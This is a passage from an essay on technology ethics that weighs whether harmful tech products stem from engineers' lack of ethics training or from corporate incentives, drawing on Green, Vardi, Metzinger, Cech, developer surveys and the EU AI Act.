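In this case, it is hard to say whom to blame, and it was hard for anyone involved to see the danger from their own position. People assign blame after the event, so assigning it better would not have warned the programmer. To see the danger, someone had to look at the whole machine and ask what assumptions each part depended on.

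Training might well help with this kind of ignorance. An engineer who has studied the Therac-25 knows to ask what the old hardware was doing before removing it. Of the three mechanisms, this one is therefore the weakest evidence against blaming a lack of ethics training and principles, at least when the ignorance is accidental. But as Green points out, executives sometimes deliberately withhold information from engineers. A programmer who believes that a translation tool is for tourists, when the client is a secret police force, can think carefully about it and still miss the problem.

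### "How to build" removes "whether to build"

Winner distinguished the decision whether to adopt a technology from later decisions about its features. For example, a town can still argue about a power line's route and tower design after the decision to build it is settled. Green thinks that people in tech ethics mostly debate these later decisions, treating AI as inevitable and asking how to build it better.

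Suppose a county hires a team to make its risk scores for defendants fairer. The team can measure error rates, choose between standards of fairness and publish its method. A team member might think the county should release more defendants without scoring anyone, but the county did not hire the team to suggest this, and the team would lose its contract if the county agreed. Every option the county considers therefore includes a score. Even if everyone on the team is conscientious and well read in moral philosophy, the county will end up with a better score without having discussed whether to use one.

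Green sees a precedent in the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, which many people remember as a model of scientific restraint. Biologists met there to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering at a time when they feared outside control. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda and treated what remained as a technical problem for biologists. They thus decided which questions biologists would answer for everyone else, although a meeting that tried to settle biological warfare might have agreed on nothing.

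### Infinite scroll

Both sides of this debate use design choices as evidence. Engineers make these choices, so better training could improve them. But companies choose which designs to keep, and a design can continue to benefit the company long after the engineer has left. Infinite scroll, which loads more posts before the reader reaches the bottom of the page, illustrates both points.

Aza Raskin designed infinite scroll in 2006, at a small software company, to save people from clicking through to the next page. In 2018 he told the BBC that he had not set out to addict anyone and now felt guilty about it. A defender of ethics training can point out that the end of a page gives people a moment to decide whether to go on, and that Raskin evidently did not think about what would happen without it. A course that taught designers to ask who might want to stop scrolling, and how they would do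 it, could have raised the problem at the start.

A critic can reply that Raskin's ignorance doesn't explain why the design spread. Social media companies sell advertisements, so they earn more when people see more posts. They would have had a reason to adopt infinite scroll even if its inventor had published it with a warning. Raskin himself told the BBC that the business models of big companies push designers towards addictive features. Joanne Cheung's article in Green's special issue likewise considers the design of social media, such as its algorithms and like buttons, alongside the financial incentives behind it, as Green explained to Hendrix in *Critical Perspectives on Ethics in Technology* (2022).

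Instagram's history supports the critic. In 2018 it began telling people when they had seen all the new posts from accounts they followed. Somebody there had noticed the problem and built a stopping point. In 2020 the company started showing suggested posts below that message, so people could keep scrolling. Google Search adopted continuous scrolling in 2021 but began removing it in 2024, saying that it had not made people significantly more satisfied with their results. A search engine earns money when people click on an advertisement, and gains much less from keeping them on the page. In these two cases the feature lasted where it made money, though two companies are a small sample and Google had other reasons for removing it, including speed.

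Ignorance is a good explanation of why someone invented infinite scroll. It may also explain some of the feature's adoption, since many designers copied what was popular. But it is a poor explanation of why companies still use infinite scroll years after its inventor publicly regretted it. Ignorance may have helped to start the harm, but teaching may no longer end it if companies have built their businesses around the feature.

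The argument about causes does not depend on how much harm infinite scroll does. People also keep scrolling because the posts are interesting or because an algorithm has learned what they like, and many are happy to do so.

### What ethics teachers reply

Teachers of ethics have an answer to each mechanism, though some answers are better than others. The charge about framing is that ethics courses discuss only how to build a technology. Courses can respond by also asking whether to build it. Instructors in MIT's skills-based ethics programme told MIT News that they teach students to decide whether a technology should exist in the first place and whether to accept industry funding. This is less help to the team working on risk scores, whose members may already know the question but have nobody to raise it with.

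The case for ethics teaching is stronger when the consequences are hidden. In *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*, Lynch and Kline propose teaching with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle explosion. Vaughan found that engineers and managers at NASA had followed their procedures and gradually come to treat signs of danger as normal. Such disasters are usually taught as stories about a hero who must defy the boss at the last minute. Lynch and Kline would rather students learned to notice how routine decisions build up risk, early enough to act without heroics. They accept Vaughan's account and conclude that engineers need more teaching, of a different kind.

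*Towards a Social Ethics of Technology* similarly criticises engineering ethics textbooks for hardly discussing project management, which matters in most of the field's famous cases. It compares studying only individual behaviour to having one shoe. The same comparison implies that dropping individual ethics would be just as inadequate.

The argument about incentives is harder for ethics teachers to answer. They can say that changing an incentive requires people who object to it. Green credits the most notable improvements in technology to collective action by activists, technology workers, journalists and scholars, and workers are unlikely to protest about something they don't think is wrong. Teaching could therefore help indirectly, by making more people willing to take part in such action. But this is a much smaller promise than the one made in 2018, that courses would produce better engineers,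 who would design better products. Some of the philosophers' allies had already given up that larger promise. A contributor to a collection of views on MIT's new computing college, published by MIT News, defended moral philosophy as a disciplined way of thinking but warned that many of the problems would be difficult to address without systemic change.

### What individuals still owe

Green thinks people can still be blamed for their work when the institutions that employ them cause harm. He told Hendrix that he often hears engineers say "I'm just an engineer" and considers it a bad excuse, because they often build a system for a particular client and know what the client will do with it, and they choose whether to trust the data that a police force gives them. He is also unimpressed by Mark Zuckerberg's repeated apologies for things Zuckerberg says he could not have foreseen, because working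 out how people will use a product is part of engineering it. Fiesler, who blames much of the trouble on teaching, makes almost the same criticism of engineers who leave the consequences to others.

This is hard to reconcile with Green's claim that individual engineers have little power. If someone else will build the screener anyway, refusing to build it seems to achieve nothing. One answer is that people can be wrong to take part in something even if it would go ahead without them. Another is that engineers have more power together than separately. A company can replace one engineer who refuses to work on a project, but it would struggle to replace 200 out of 300. On this view, engineers have a duty to organise with colleagues as well as to make good design decisions, and a course about individual dilemmas leaves out organising, which is the more useful of the two.

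Executives are a harder case for the objection, because they set the incentives that supposedly leave everyone else without a choice. Green quotes a magazine article suggesting that if a handful of people have so much power, it is worth trying to make them more ethical. He regards this as more of the same individualism. He has a point about most companies, where a chief executive who gave up too much profit would risk losing the job. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could accept lower profits and shareholders could not remove him. Meta's incentives are therefore partly a matter of what he cares about, which is the sort of thing the deficit diagnosis was about, though a lack of ethics training seems unlikely to be the problem in his case.

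### What the two views predict

The two explanations are worth arguing about only if they lead to different expectations, which they do when each is a claim about the main cause.

| Situation | If a lack of ethics is the main cause | If incentives are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains its engineers and keeps its targets | Fewer harmful features | Little change where the harm is profitable |
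| A company changes its targets and trains nobody | Little change until staff learn to see the harm | Fewer harmful features |
| Ethics staff propose some cheap fixes and some costly ones | Managers who understand the problem accept many of both | Managers accept mainly the cheap ones |

On cheap and costly fixes, Metcalf and colleagues found that companies tended to define ethics as things they were not yet doing but could do within their existing structures. This fits the incentives view, although the evidence comes from staff describing their work, not from a count of proposals. The other two rows would be better tested by comparing companies, or the same company before and after a change, but critics of tech ethics have mostly offered stories about single companies.

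The incentives view can also become too easy to defend, because almost any decision looks profitable to someone who searches for a motive afterwards. When a company ignores its ethics staff, a critic can say it put profit first, and when it follows their advice, the critic can call the change ethics washing or find a way it helped the business. To avoid this, critics have to say beforehand what would count as a real change. A fair example would be a company dropping a feature that brings in a tenth of its revenue when no law or boycott is expected.

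Amazon's résumé screener is still hard to explain on the incentives view, since the company gained nothing from the bias. Green could point to another of his structural causes, the exclusion of women from technology design, and say that a team with more women would have noticed the bias sooner. That may be right, but it still attributes the harm to something the team failed to notice. It differs from the deficit diagnosis mainly in the remedy, which is to hire different people instead of teaching the current team.

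### Who should act

It is unclear who should change the structure. Green admits that his approach will not yield clear answers, and recommends combining ethics with activism, policy reform and new engineering practices. Silbey wants universities to change what they teach. When Hendrix suggested that companies need major regulation, Green agreed, but warned that companies can capture regulation as well as ethics. Microsoft supported a Washington State facial recognition bill that was much weaker than civil rights groups wanted. All these people and bodies have some influence over the structure but none of them controls it, so the problem of many hands also applies to changing it.

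Nissenbaum proposed that computing develop an explicit standard of care against which people could judge a developer's work. She also argued for strict liability for defective software sold to the public, meaning that sellers pay for the damage even if nobody can show they were careless. A patient burned by a machine like the Therac-25 would not have to find out which programmer or manager made the mistake. The manufacturer, the one party in a position to examine the whole machine, would have to pay. Strict liability works best when there is a defect and an identifiable injury. It would be much harder to apply to infinite scroll, which does exactly what its designer intended and takes a few minutes at a time from people who mostly chose to be on the app.

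## The case for law instead of ethics

If companies keep harmful features because they are profitable, a government can make those features illegal or expensive. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi argued for this in *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?*, published in January 2019 in the ACM's main magazine, which he used to edit. He wrote that he had nothing against ethics but doubted that a lack of it was the problem or that more of it was the remedy.

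Vardi's argument starts from the business model of internet companies, which earn money mainly by collecting personal data and using it to target advertisements. He believed this model led directly to Cambridge Analytica. Because the model is very profitable and, in many countries, legal, he thought it unreasonable to expect companies to give it up over ethical qualms. He argued that a society that finds the model offensive should change the law.

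Vardi's claim about qualms is plausible for a company's main source of income, but less so for everything else the company does. Amazon gave up its résumé screener without a court order, although sex discrimination in hiring was already illegal and the company may have feared lawsuits. Vardi's argument applies best to the advertising business and applies little to harms from which companies gain nothing.

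A bigger difficulty is that lobbying is also profitable and legal. Vardi notes that the industry has fought off regulation for decades by saying that it stifles innovation. Companies that won't give up a business model voluntarily will also fight a law against it, so the law needs broad public support, which it is unlikely to get unless people think the companies are doing something wrong. Vardi partly agrees. He writes that countries ban the trade in human organs because people find it repugnant, but enforce the ban through public policy rather than a debate about ethics. On this view, ethical judgement still matters, but society should act on it through voters and legislators rather than rely on the consciences of engineers or executives.

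### Road deaths

Vardi draws an analogy to car crashes, which kill more than a million people a year, though the fatality rate has been falling for a century. He attributes the decline to safer cars, safer roads, driver licensing and drunk-driving laws, and points out that nobody solved the problem by giving drivers ethics training.

Seat belts illustrate his point. New American cars had to have them from 1968, and public campaigns urged people to wear them, but in the early 1980s only about one person in seven did. States began requiring people to wear them in 1984, and use has since risen to about 90%.

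However, drivers correspond to the users of digital technology, and the deficit diagnosis is about the people who build it, so the closer comparison is with ethics training for car designers. Here too the history mostly supports Vardi, since engineers knew how to make cars safer well before Congress voted in 1966 to set safety standards. But Congress acted the year after Ralph Nader, in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, accused carmakers of putting styling and profit ahead of people's lives. Similarly, American drunk-driving laws became much tougher after 1980, when a woman whose daughter had died in a crash founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Both campaigns persuaded people that something they had put up with was wrong. This "ethics outrage", which Vardi contrasts with law, helped to produce the laws he admires.

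Driver licensing, one item on Vardi's own list, is partly a training requirement. People have to learn the rules of the road and pass a test before they may drive alone. Licensing differs from a typical ethics course in that a driver who ignores the lessons can lose the licence.

### Vardi's change of mind

Vardi later took back part of his argument. In *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior* (March 2022), he still described the data-collecting business model as legal and enormously profitable, but now called it unethical. Under the ACM code, computing professionals should support the public good, and he thought it would be extremely difficult to argue that this model does so. He pointed out that Google funds the $1 million prize for the ACM's highest award, and asked how the ACM should apply its code to the people who lead such companies.

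In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, published in December 2024, he still wanted laws but now thought there was an ethics crisis as well, because most employees of the big technology companies did not seem to ask whether their work served the public good. His example was Uber under its former chief executive Travis Kalanick, when many employees knew that the company was misbehaving and stayed. He cited the writer Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get people to understand something when their salary depends on not understanding it.

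This still differs considerably from the deficit diagnosis. If people's salaries stop them from understanding, a course will mostly give them reasons they are paid to ignore. In Rest's terms, Vardi describes a failure of motivation. One reader objected beneath the column that it was unfair to blame workers who have few options. Another, who had worked at Google for 17 years before moving to Meta, replied that these companies have jobs in keeping users safe and in understanding and obeying the law, though such jobs are not the easiest way to get promoted. This reply fits Vardi's original column rather well, since companies need staff for legal compliance only when laws apply to them.

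### The charge that ethics delays law

In 2019 Vardi thought ethics would achieve little against a profitable business model. Other critics think it does harm, because talking about ethics lets companies and governments delay legislation. Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that ethics was becoming the new form of industry self-regulation. Because so many sets of principles are available, a company can choose the one that restricts it least, which Wagner called ethics shopping. He did not reject all ethical commitments, but he wanted, among other things, outsiders to be able to oversee them and companies to say what would happen if a commitment conflicted with the law.

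The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge as a member of a European Union (EU) expert group that wrote ethics guidelines for AI, published in April 2019. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 23 of the group's 52 members came from companies, three came from industry associations, and four were experts in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague had to define "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry members pressed to have the term removed, and the final text contained neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

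Metzinger called this ethics washing, and believed that companies joined such debates to postpone or prevent legislation. The expert group was also supposed to recommend laws, but it suspended that work in November 2018 because it feared the ethics guidelines would be late. The work was still on hold when the guidelines came out five months later. The members then had only until June to finish their recommendations, so the pause may have rushed the legal work more than it postponed it.

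Industry was not behind every deletion. Metzinger also lost a section on the long-term risks of AI after two other members, an ethicist and a philosopher, threatened to leave the group if it stayed in. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. Although Metzinger is the best-known critic of ethics washing, Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reports that he wanted better ethics as well as binding laws, with universities rather than companies leading the debate. A year later, he and another member of the group criticised the European Commission's plans for AI because they contained hardly any ethics and no proposal to train experts in it, as Peschl recounts.

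### Ochigame on industry money

Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, made the most sweeping version of the charge in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). Ochigame argued that technology companies promoted and funded the field to avoid legal restrictions. In this account, the industry will accept voluntary principles and mild laws that require technical adjustments, such as tests for bias, but it opposes laws that would restrict or ban a profitable technology. Ochigame also argued that most well-funded research on ethical AI supports the industry's position by focusing on how to adjust technologies instead of whether to allow them.

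Ochigame's main evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, a group that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016. In 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California law that would abolish cash bail but expand the use of risk scores to decide who stays in jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed any such use of the scores, and objected that the draft treated the problem as a technical one that better data could solve. Joichi Ito, then director of the Media Lab, agreed in a private message that the Partnership tended to "water down stuff we try to say". The final statement did add that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing.

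This shows that an industry group preferred a milder position than some of its academic members did. It is weaker evidence that companies were protecting their profits, because none of the big firms in the Partnership sold such scores, as Ochigame says. The statement also can't have done much to shape the treatment of defendants, since California's voters rejected the law in 2020 before it took effect.

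In another of Ochigame's examples, the relationship between ethics and law is different, because the prospect of regulation led Microsoft to pay for research on fairness. Cynthia Dwork, the lead author of an influential early paper on algorithmic fairness, told Ochigame that managers at Microsoft had encouraged the work because the company was building an advertising system and wanted it to be "free of regulatory problems". A weaker threat of regulation would probably have led to less of this research.

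Industry money can still bias a field. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of AI ethics with the tobacco industry's funding of health research, which is widely accepted to have lowered the quality of that research. But *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites an older study in which academics with industry funding published more than others and found that the money let them study newer and more interesting topics. It also cites work on conflicts of interest in peer review at FAccT, the main conference on fairness in computing.

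Some of the institutions that took corporate money did not act as a corporate lobby would want. Microsoft and Google partly funded New York University's AI Now Institute, according to Ochigame. At the institute's 2018 conference, the human rights expert Philip Alston joked that he wanted to "strangle ethics", because he thought it was displacing human rights law. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021 after Google pushed out the leaders of its AI ethics team. People had been writing codes and papers on computer ethics for decades before the lobby took an interest, though Ochigame called AI ethics a field "conjured by a corporate lobby".

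### Do softer remedies crowd out laws?

Companies want to delay legislation, but this does not show that promoting ethics delays it. The best experiments on this question come from other subjects. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein distinguish policies that try to change individuals' behaviour within a system (the i-frame) from policies that change the system's rules and incentives (the s-frame). Both spent years promoting i-frame policies and now think this was a mistake. They argue that these policies have had modest effects and have drawn attention and support away from taxes and regulation. They add that companies have long encouraged the focus on individuals, as when BP popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

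Nudges, which are small changes in how people see a choice, such as a reminder letter, have had modest effects. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examined 126 trials by two American organisations that design them. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Someone who has read only the published trials could easily think nudges are a reasonable substitute for a law.

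In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) tested the claim about lost support in six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Support for a carbon tax was lower when participants could also choose a nudge that would sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Participants had apparently hoped that the nudge would solve the problem cheaply.

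An ethics course for engineers may not have the same effect. A carbon tax raises participants' bills, so they have a reason to welcome an alternative. Restrictions on data collection seem to cost mainly the companies, though users might lose some free services. People also don't usually have to choose between a course and a law. Even on climate, the evidence is mixed. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) found that getting people to focus on their own green behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it.

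A closer parallel comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019). The researchers told voters, activists and government officials about companies that had voluntarily adopted modest environmental standards. All three groups became less supportive of strict government regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined in. AI principles resemble these standards much more than ethics courses do, because companies publicly announce them as limits on their own conduct. If the result carries over, companies' promises threaten legislation more than university ethics courses do. But the researchers measured opinions about pollution over a short period, and a scandal can revive support for regulation.

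Europe's experience suggests that ethics does not prevent law altogether. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, a binding law whose preamble refers to the 2019 guidelines and lists their principles. It bans some kinds of social scoring and, with exceptions, the use of live facial recognition by police in public places. It also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. Metzinger's list had covered all three subjects. The Act does not apply to military AI, so his red line on autonomous weapons is still missing. The debate about ethics may have delayed the Act, but it also seems to have produced early versions of some of its rules.

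### Why law needs ethics

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti thinks critics of ethics washing have overreacted. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she uses "ethics bashing" to mean equating moral philosophy with a company's ethics board, or treating it as a rival to law and political action. But she also argues, in the longer version of the paper in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), that companies' ethics efforts are by and large wrong, and that serious moral reasoning leads to demands for effective laws and outside checks.

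Her example of surveillance shows what moral reasoning adds. Suppose a legislature agrees that companies collect too much data about people. If the problem is that people who feel watched censor themselves, the law might still allow uses of data that help people pursue worthwhile goals, such as finding a good job. If the problem is that the data leads to discrimination and other harms, the law should aim to reduce those harms. If secret surveillance insults people's dignity however well companies use the data, the law should ban it almost entirely. Vardi's advice to pass a law does not help a legislator choose among these options.

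Companies can also use law much as they use ethics, as Salomé Viljoen argues in the same collection. In 2017 Uber faced complaints about sexual harassment at its headquarters and about drivers' pay. It hired a former US attorney general to investigate the harassment and replaced its chief executive, but it did not change how it paid drivers. Obeying the law more strictly made Uber look reformed without changing its business model, because harassment was illegal but harsh contracts were not. In Virginia, Amazon increased its political donations tenfold over four years and then persuaded legislators to pass a privacy bill that it had drafted. Anyone who calls ethics useless because companies can capture it has to explain why law is different. Law does have one advantage, since a court can enforce a good law against a company that dislikes it.

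Pope Leo XIV has taken a position close to Vardi's original one. According to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known and that institutions, especially international ones, are needed to put them into practice. Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw the United Nations' main statement of AI principles, likewise wants democracies to build laws and institutions instead of relying on companies. In *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, Ramos (2026) argues that governments still have leverage because companies want access to their markets. They are probably right that another list of principles would add little. But an institution that applies a known principle such as fairness still has to decide what it means in a particular case, as the dispute over courtroom risk scores showed, and its staff will need the ability to reason about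 such questions.

### A law that requires training

The AI Act includes a small version of the remedy implied by the deficit diagnosis. Article 4, which began to apply in February 2025, requires companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff have enough "AI literacy". The Act defines this as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Organisations must take into account what their staff already know and whom the system will be used on. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool therefore has to consider whether its doctors understand AI well enough, as well as relying on the engineers' knowledge.

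AI literacy covers less than ethics training. An engineer could learn that a résumé screener may discriminate without discussing whether men and women should get interviews at equal rates. In Rest's model, the duty to teach AI literacy mainly helps people notice a problem. It is also a much weaker requirement than a driving test, because employers decide what to teach and no exam is required.

In November 2025, nine months after the duty took effect, the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training. The proposal was part of a package meant to reduce the burden of digital regulation on business. The legal training requirement was subject to the same pressure as any other rule that costs companies money.

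## Do developers notice ethical problems, and can they act on them?

Many computing degrees do not require ethics teaching, so claim (a) is partly right about training. But people who have never taken an ethics course may still notice that a product could hurt someone and worry about it. If most developers already do, teaching them to notice problems will add little. Surveys and interviews suggest that many developers see ethical problems in their work but have trouble acting on them. They provide much less evidence about developers who notice nothing, and studies of students give some reason to think that concern is weaker than it should be.

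### What developers worry about

In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on, without defining "ethical". In 2022 they received 115 answers, mostly from North America and Europe, and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Only one interviewee worked for a big technology company at the time. Others wrote software for banks, insurers, governments, charities and farms.

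Seventeen respondents described concerns about military uses of their work, such as navigation software for drones. Fourteen worried about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance of workers or citizens. Many of the examples were ordinary. One interface falsely told shoppers that an item was almost out of stock. Another system sent what people typed into a sign-up form to a marketing platform before they submitted it. Recognising what is wrong with either doesn't require ethics training, but Widder and colleagues did not ask respondents whether they had studied ethics, so the answers cannot show that people spot such problems without it.

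The concerns differed in how much of the employer's business they called into question, and this affected the response. One engineer reported a fault in a crane-safety simulation. Several crane accidents had been well publicised, so the company investigated and found a data-entry error. The same engineer objected to a feature that rounded the map coordinates of houses, because it would wrongly deny some owners insurance. He suggested that the software flag houses near the boundary for a further check. The client told him she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. He noticed and reported both problems, but the outcome depended on whether anyone above him wanted them fixed.

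Some concerns had no technical fix. A consultant had to help a lender find customers likely to take on "unsustainable amounts of debt". An engineer who worked on fraud prevention at a payday lender thought his own work was fine but objected to the lending itself. He felt he could hardly raise this, since it amounted to asking the founders to close the company.

### Ways of objecting

Engineers who wanted a change often argued for it on grounds other than ethics. One researcher worried that a facial recognition project would help surveillance. He persuaded his managers to have the team check whether two pictures show the same person, instead of identifying who is in a picture. He stressed that the team was too small for identification, which is harder, and this argument worked whether or not his managers shared his worry. In Rest's terms, he was good at the last step, acting, which depends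 on knowing what a manager will listen to.

Others refused, openly or covertly. Someone whose employer wanted to get round spam filters deliberately wrote a tool that worked badly. An engineer who thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients dared his manager to fire him, and management reconsidered the update. Quitting or turning down work had mixed results. One client cancelled a project after the contractor left. But another person turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and wondered whether it would have been better to take the job and do it badly.

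### What held them back

When Widder and colleagues asked what had made it harder to act on ethical concerns, one respondent wrote "Money." Others had families to support. One interviewee found it easier to act after life insurance money from a father's death made the salary unnecessary. Immigrants on American H-1B work visas face an extra risk, because they may have to leave the country if they lose their job and don't find another quickly.

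Hostile, hierarchical workplaces discouraged people from objecting, but so did friendly bosses, because confronting them felt awkward. One interviewee found it easier to object when working remotely because he cared less about his manager's opinion. People working outside business also faced pressure. An engineer on a humanitarian project said the project largely served donors who wanted to keep refugees out of Europe.

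Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics teaching should help engineers both to spot problems and to gain the power to fix them, especially by acting together. They cite Zunger's Boston Globe article as an example of the view they reject, that the problem is unimaginative engineers and the solution is training. This is a little unfair to Zunger, who also wanted the profession to enforce its rules.

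How the researchers recruited respondents weakens the conclusion. They relied partly on channels about software ethics, and people with no concerns had little reason to answer. As they acknowledge, the study cannot show how common any concern is. It also cannot show that lack of power is a bigger obstacle than lack of awareness. Suppose 1,000 developers each work on a harmful feature, 100 notice the harm, and 10 of those stop it. A survey of the 100 would find that nine in ten lacked the power to act, and would miss the 900 who noticed nothing. The result would be the same if 900 had noticed and 90 had succeeded, but teaching people to notice would be far more useful in the first case.

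### How common concern is

For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) paid 217 software practitioners from an online panel to answer questions, so people had a reason to take part even if ethics didn't interest them. About 57% said their employer's software raised ethical issues, though only 8% reported several. Of the 181 who answered a further question, 38% said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical.

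Those who reported issues were better able to act on them than many of the engineers in the 2022 interviews. Only a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene, and 27% said their views rarely or never influenced the final product, so a clear majority had at least some influence. But many of the issues were also smaller, such as software that nobody had tested with a screen reader for blind users, and it is easier to win an argument about that than about payday lending.

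The 57% figure is not a good estimate for the whole industry. Olson and colleagues gave respondents a definition and a list of ethical issues beforehand, which probably reminded them of problems. They also went back to recruit more women and more people from poorer countries, and about a third of the final sample lived in Africa. Answers differed between groups; for example, Black and South Asian respondents were more likely than white respondents to say their views had influenced the product.

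Developers in Silicon Valley and the surrounding Bay Area also seem well aware that technology can do harm. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 of them in mid-2024. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. About 78% agreed that technology can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals such as fair elections and civil liberties, and 12% disagreed.

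The researchers then asked what respondents would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for instance by creating a security feature that could help surveil citizens. About 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the matter. IT Brew reported the figures correctly, but described the 74% as three-quarters of software developers without mentioning that the whole sample came from one part of California. Miklian and Hoelscher warn that the sample was not random and call their results exploratory.

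The answers to this question are hard to interpret. People like to appear principled in surveys, so fewer than 26% might refuse in practice. The example is also ambiguous, because a tool that records who logs in to a company's network could help someone spy on people, but a developer might build it with a clear conscience. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that respondents complied because of job pressure, a sense of duty or a belief that someone else would do the work anyway, but they report no data on respondents' reasons.

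Nearly 90% of the social media employees in the study had seen colleagues or managers build political or ideological bias into algorithms or content, yet more than half said they would build the restrictive feature without significant objection. These developers could probably see that software can favour one side, so their willingness to build the feature likely had another cause.

### Engineers who report no dilemmas

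Some engineers say they never face ethical problems. In *Perspectives of Engineers on Ethical Dilemmas in the Workplace*, Bielefeldt and Canney (2016) asked 504 engineers from many fields about 719 jobs. In 31% of the jobs, the engineer had never felt confronted with a dilemma about how the work affected people, society or the environment. In another 34%, dilemmas were infrequent and did not trouble the engineer much. Only 15 people had left a job mainly because of a dilemma, which amounts to 2% of the jobs. Graduates in electrical and computer engineering were the most likely to report no dilemmas, but the sample included few of them.

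Some people who report no dilemmas probably have harmless jobs, while others probably fail to notice problems. Among engineers who described two jobs, the answers for the two were only weakly correlated, at 0.21, so the job evidently made a difference. But engineers with a stronger sense of social responsibility also reported more frequent or more troubling dilemmas. The average responsibility score, on a seven-point scale, rose from 5.34 among engineers who had never met a dilemma to 5.94 among those who had left a job over one. Engineers who care more may notice more dilemmas, or meeting a dilemma may make them care more.

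### Engineering students lose interest in public welfare

A study of engineering students gives stronger evidence that something is missing. For *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (Cech, 2014), the sociologist Erin Cech followed 326 students at MIT, Olin, Smith and the University of Massachusetts. She surveyed them in their first year, again in their third or fourth, and, if they became engineers, 18 months after graduation. Their concern for public welfare fell on all four of her measures, and it did not return among those who took engineering jobs.

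An earlier paper, *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010), gives average scores for 245 students from the same project. They rated how important various things were to a successful career, from 1 (very unimportant) to 5 (very important).

| Importance to a successful career | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 |
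| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 |

Third-year students still rated ethical responsibilities highly, but their interest in what technology does and how people use it had fallen much more. That interest helps engineers notice dangers. A student could therefore graduate with a sincere belief in professional ethics but little inclination to look for situations where it applies.

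In a 2014 interview with the National Society of Professional Engineers, *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?*, Cech blamed the decline on three beliefs that students pick up as they learn to be engineers. The first is that engineers should keep politics and culture out of technical work. The second is that technical and social skills are separate, and that the technical ones are worth more. The third is that people succeed or fail on merit, which makes it seem pointless for engineers to think about poverty.

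She gave the example of a laboratory designing software to help autistic children recognise facial expressions. When high school students visited, several could not get it to work, and one pointed out that it failed on Black people. Everyone in the laboratory was white, and nobody had thought to try it on anyone else. As with Amazon's résumé screener, the designers had nothing to gain from the fault and would presumably have fixed it if they had noticed.

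Cech's findings help both sides of the argument. They support claim (a), since many engineers seem to start work with less concern for the public than they had when they arrived at university at 18. But Cech describes students learning from their degree that ethical questions are not part of engineering, whereas "lack of ethics training" suggests a gap that a course could fill. If she is right, universities are producing the deficit. Critics of tech ethics favour this sort of institutional explanation, although they usually blame companies more than universities.

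As a remedy, Cech, like Fiesler and the Harvard teachers, would build ethics into the technical courses. She would put questions about public welfare into ordinary homework and exams. This idea has some support, because students who thought in their first year that their programme emphasised ethical and social issues expressed more concern later.

However, it is uncertain how much of the decline the degree caused. Students who already cared about ethics may have been quicker to notice when their programme emphasised it. In the 2010 analysis, the programme's emphasis, together with the student's gender and college, explained only about 5% of the variation in how much students' overall scores changed. Smith and Olin had tried to give ethics and society a larger place in engineering, yet students' beliefs varied little between the four colleges. Cech also did not compare engineering students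 with students in other subjects, so part of the decline may be an ordinary loss of first-year enthusiasm. She told NSPE that the sample was too small for her study to be conclusive.

*Disengaging or disappearing* also raises the possibility that the most socially motivated students leave engineering. This cannot explain the figures in the table, which cover only students who stayed. But if they do leave, the profession has fewer engineers who care about social issues, both because some students stop caring and because some of those who care most go elsewhere.

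### Computing students and their peers

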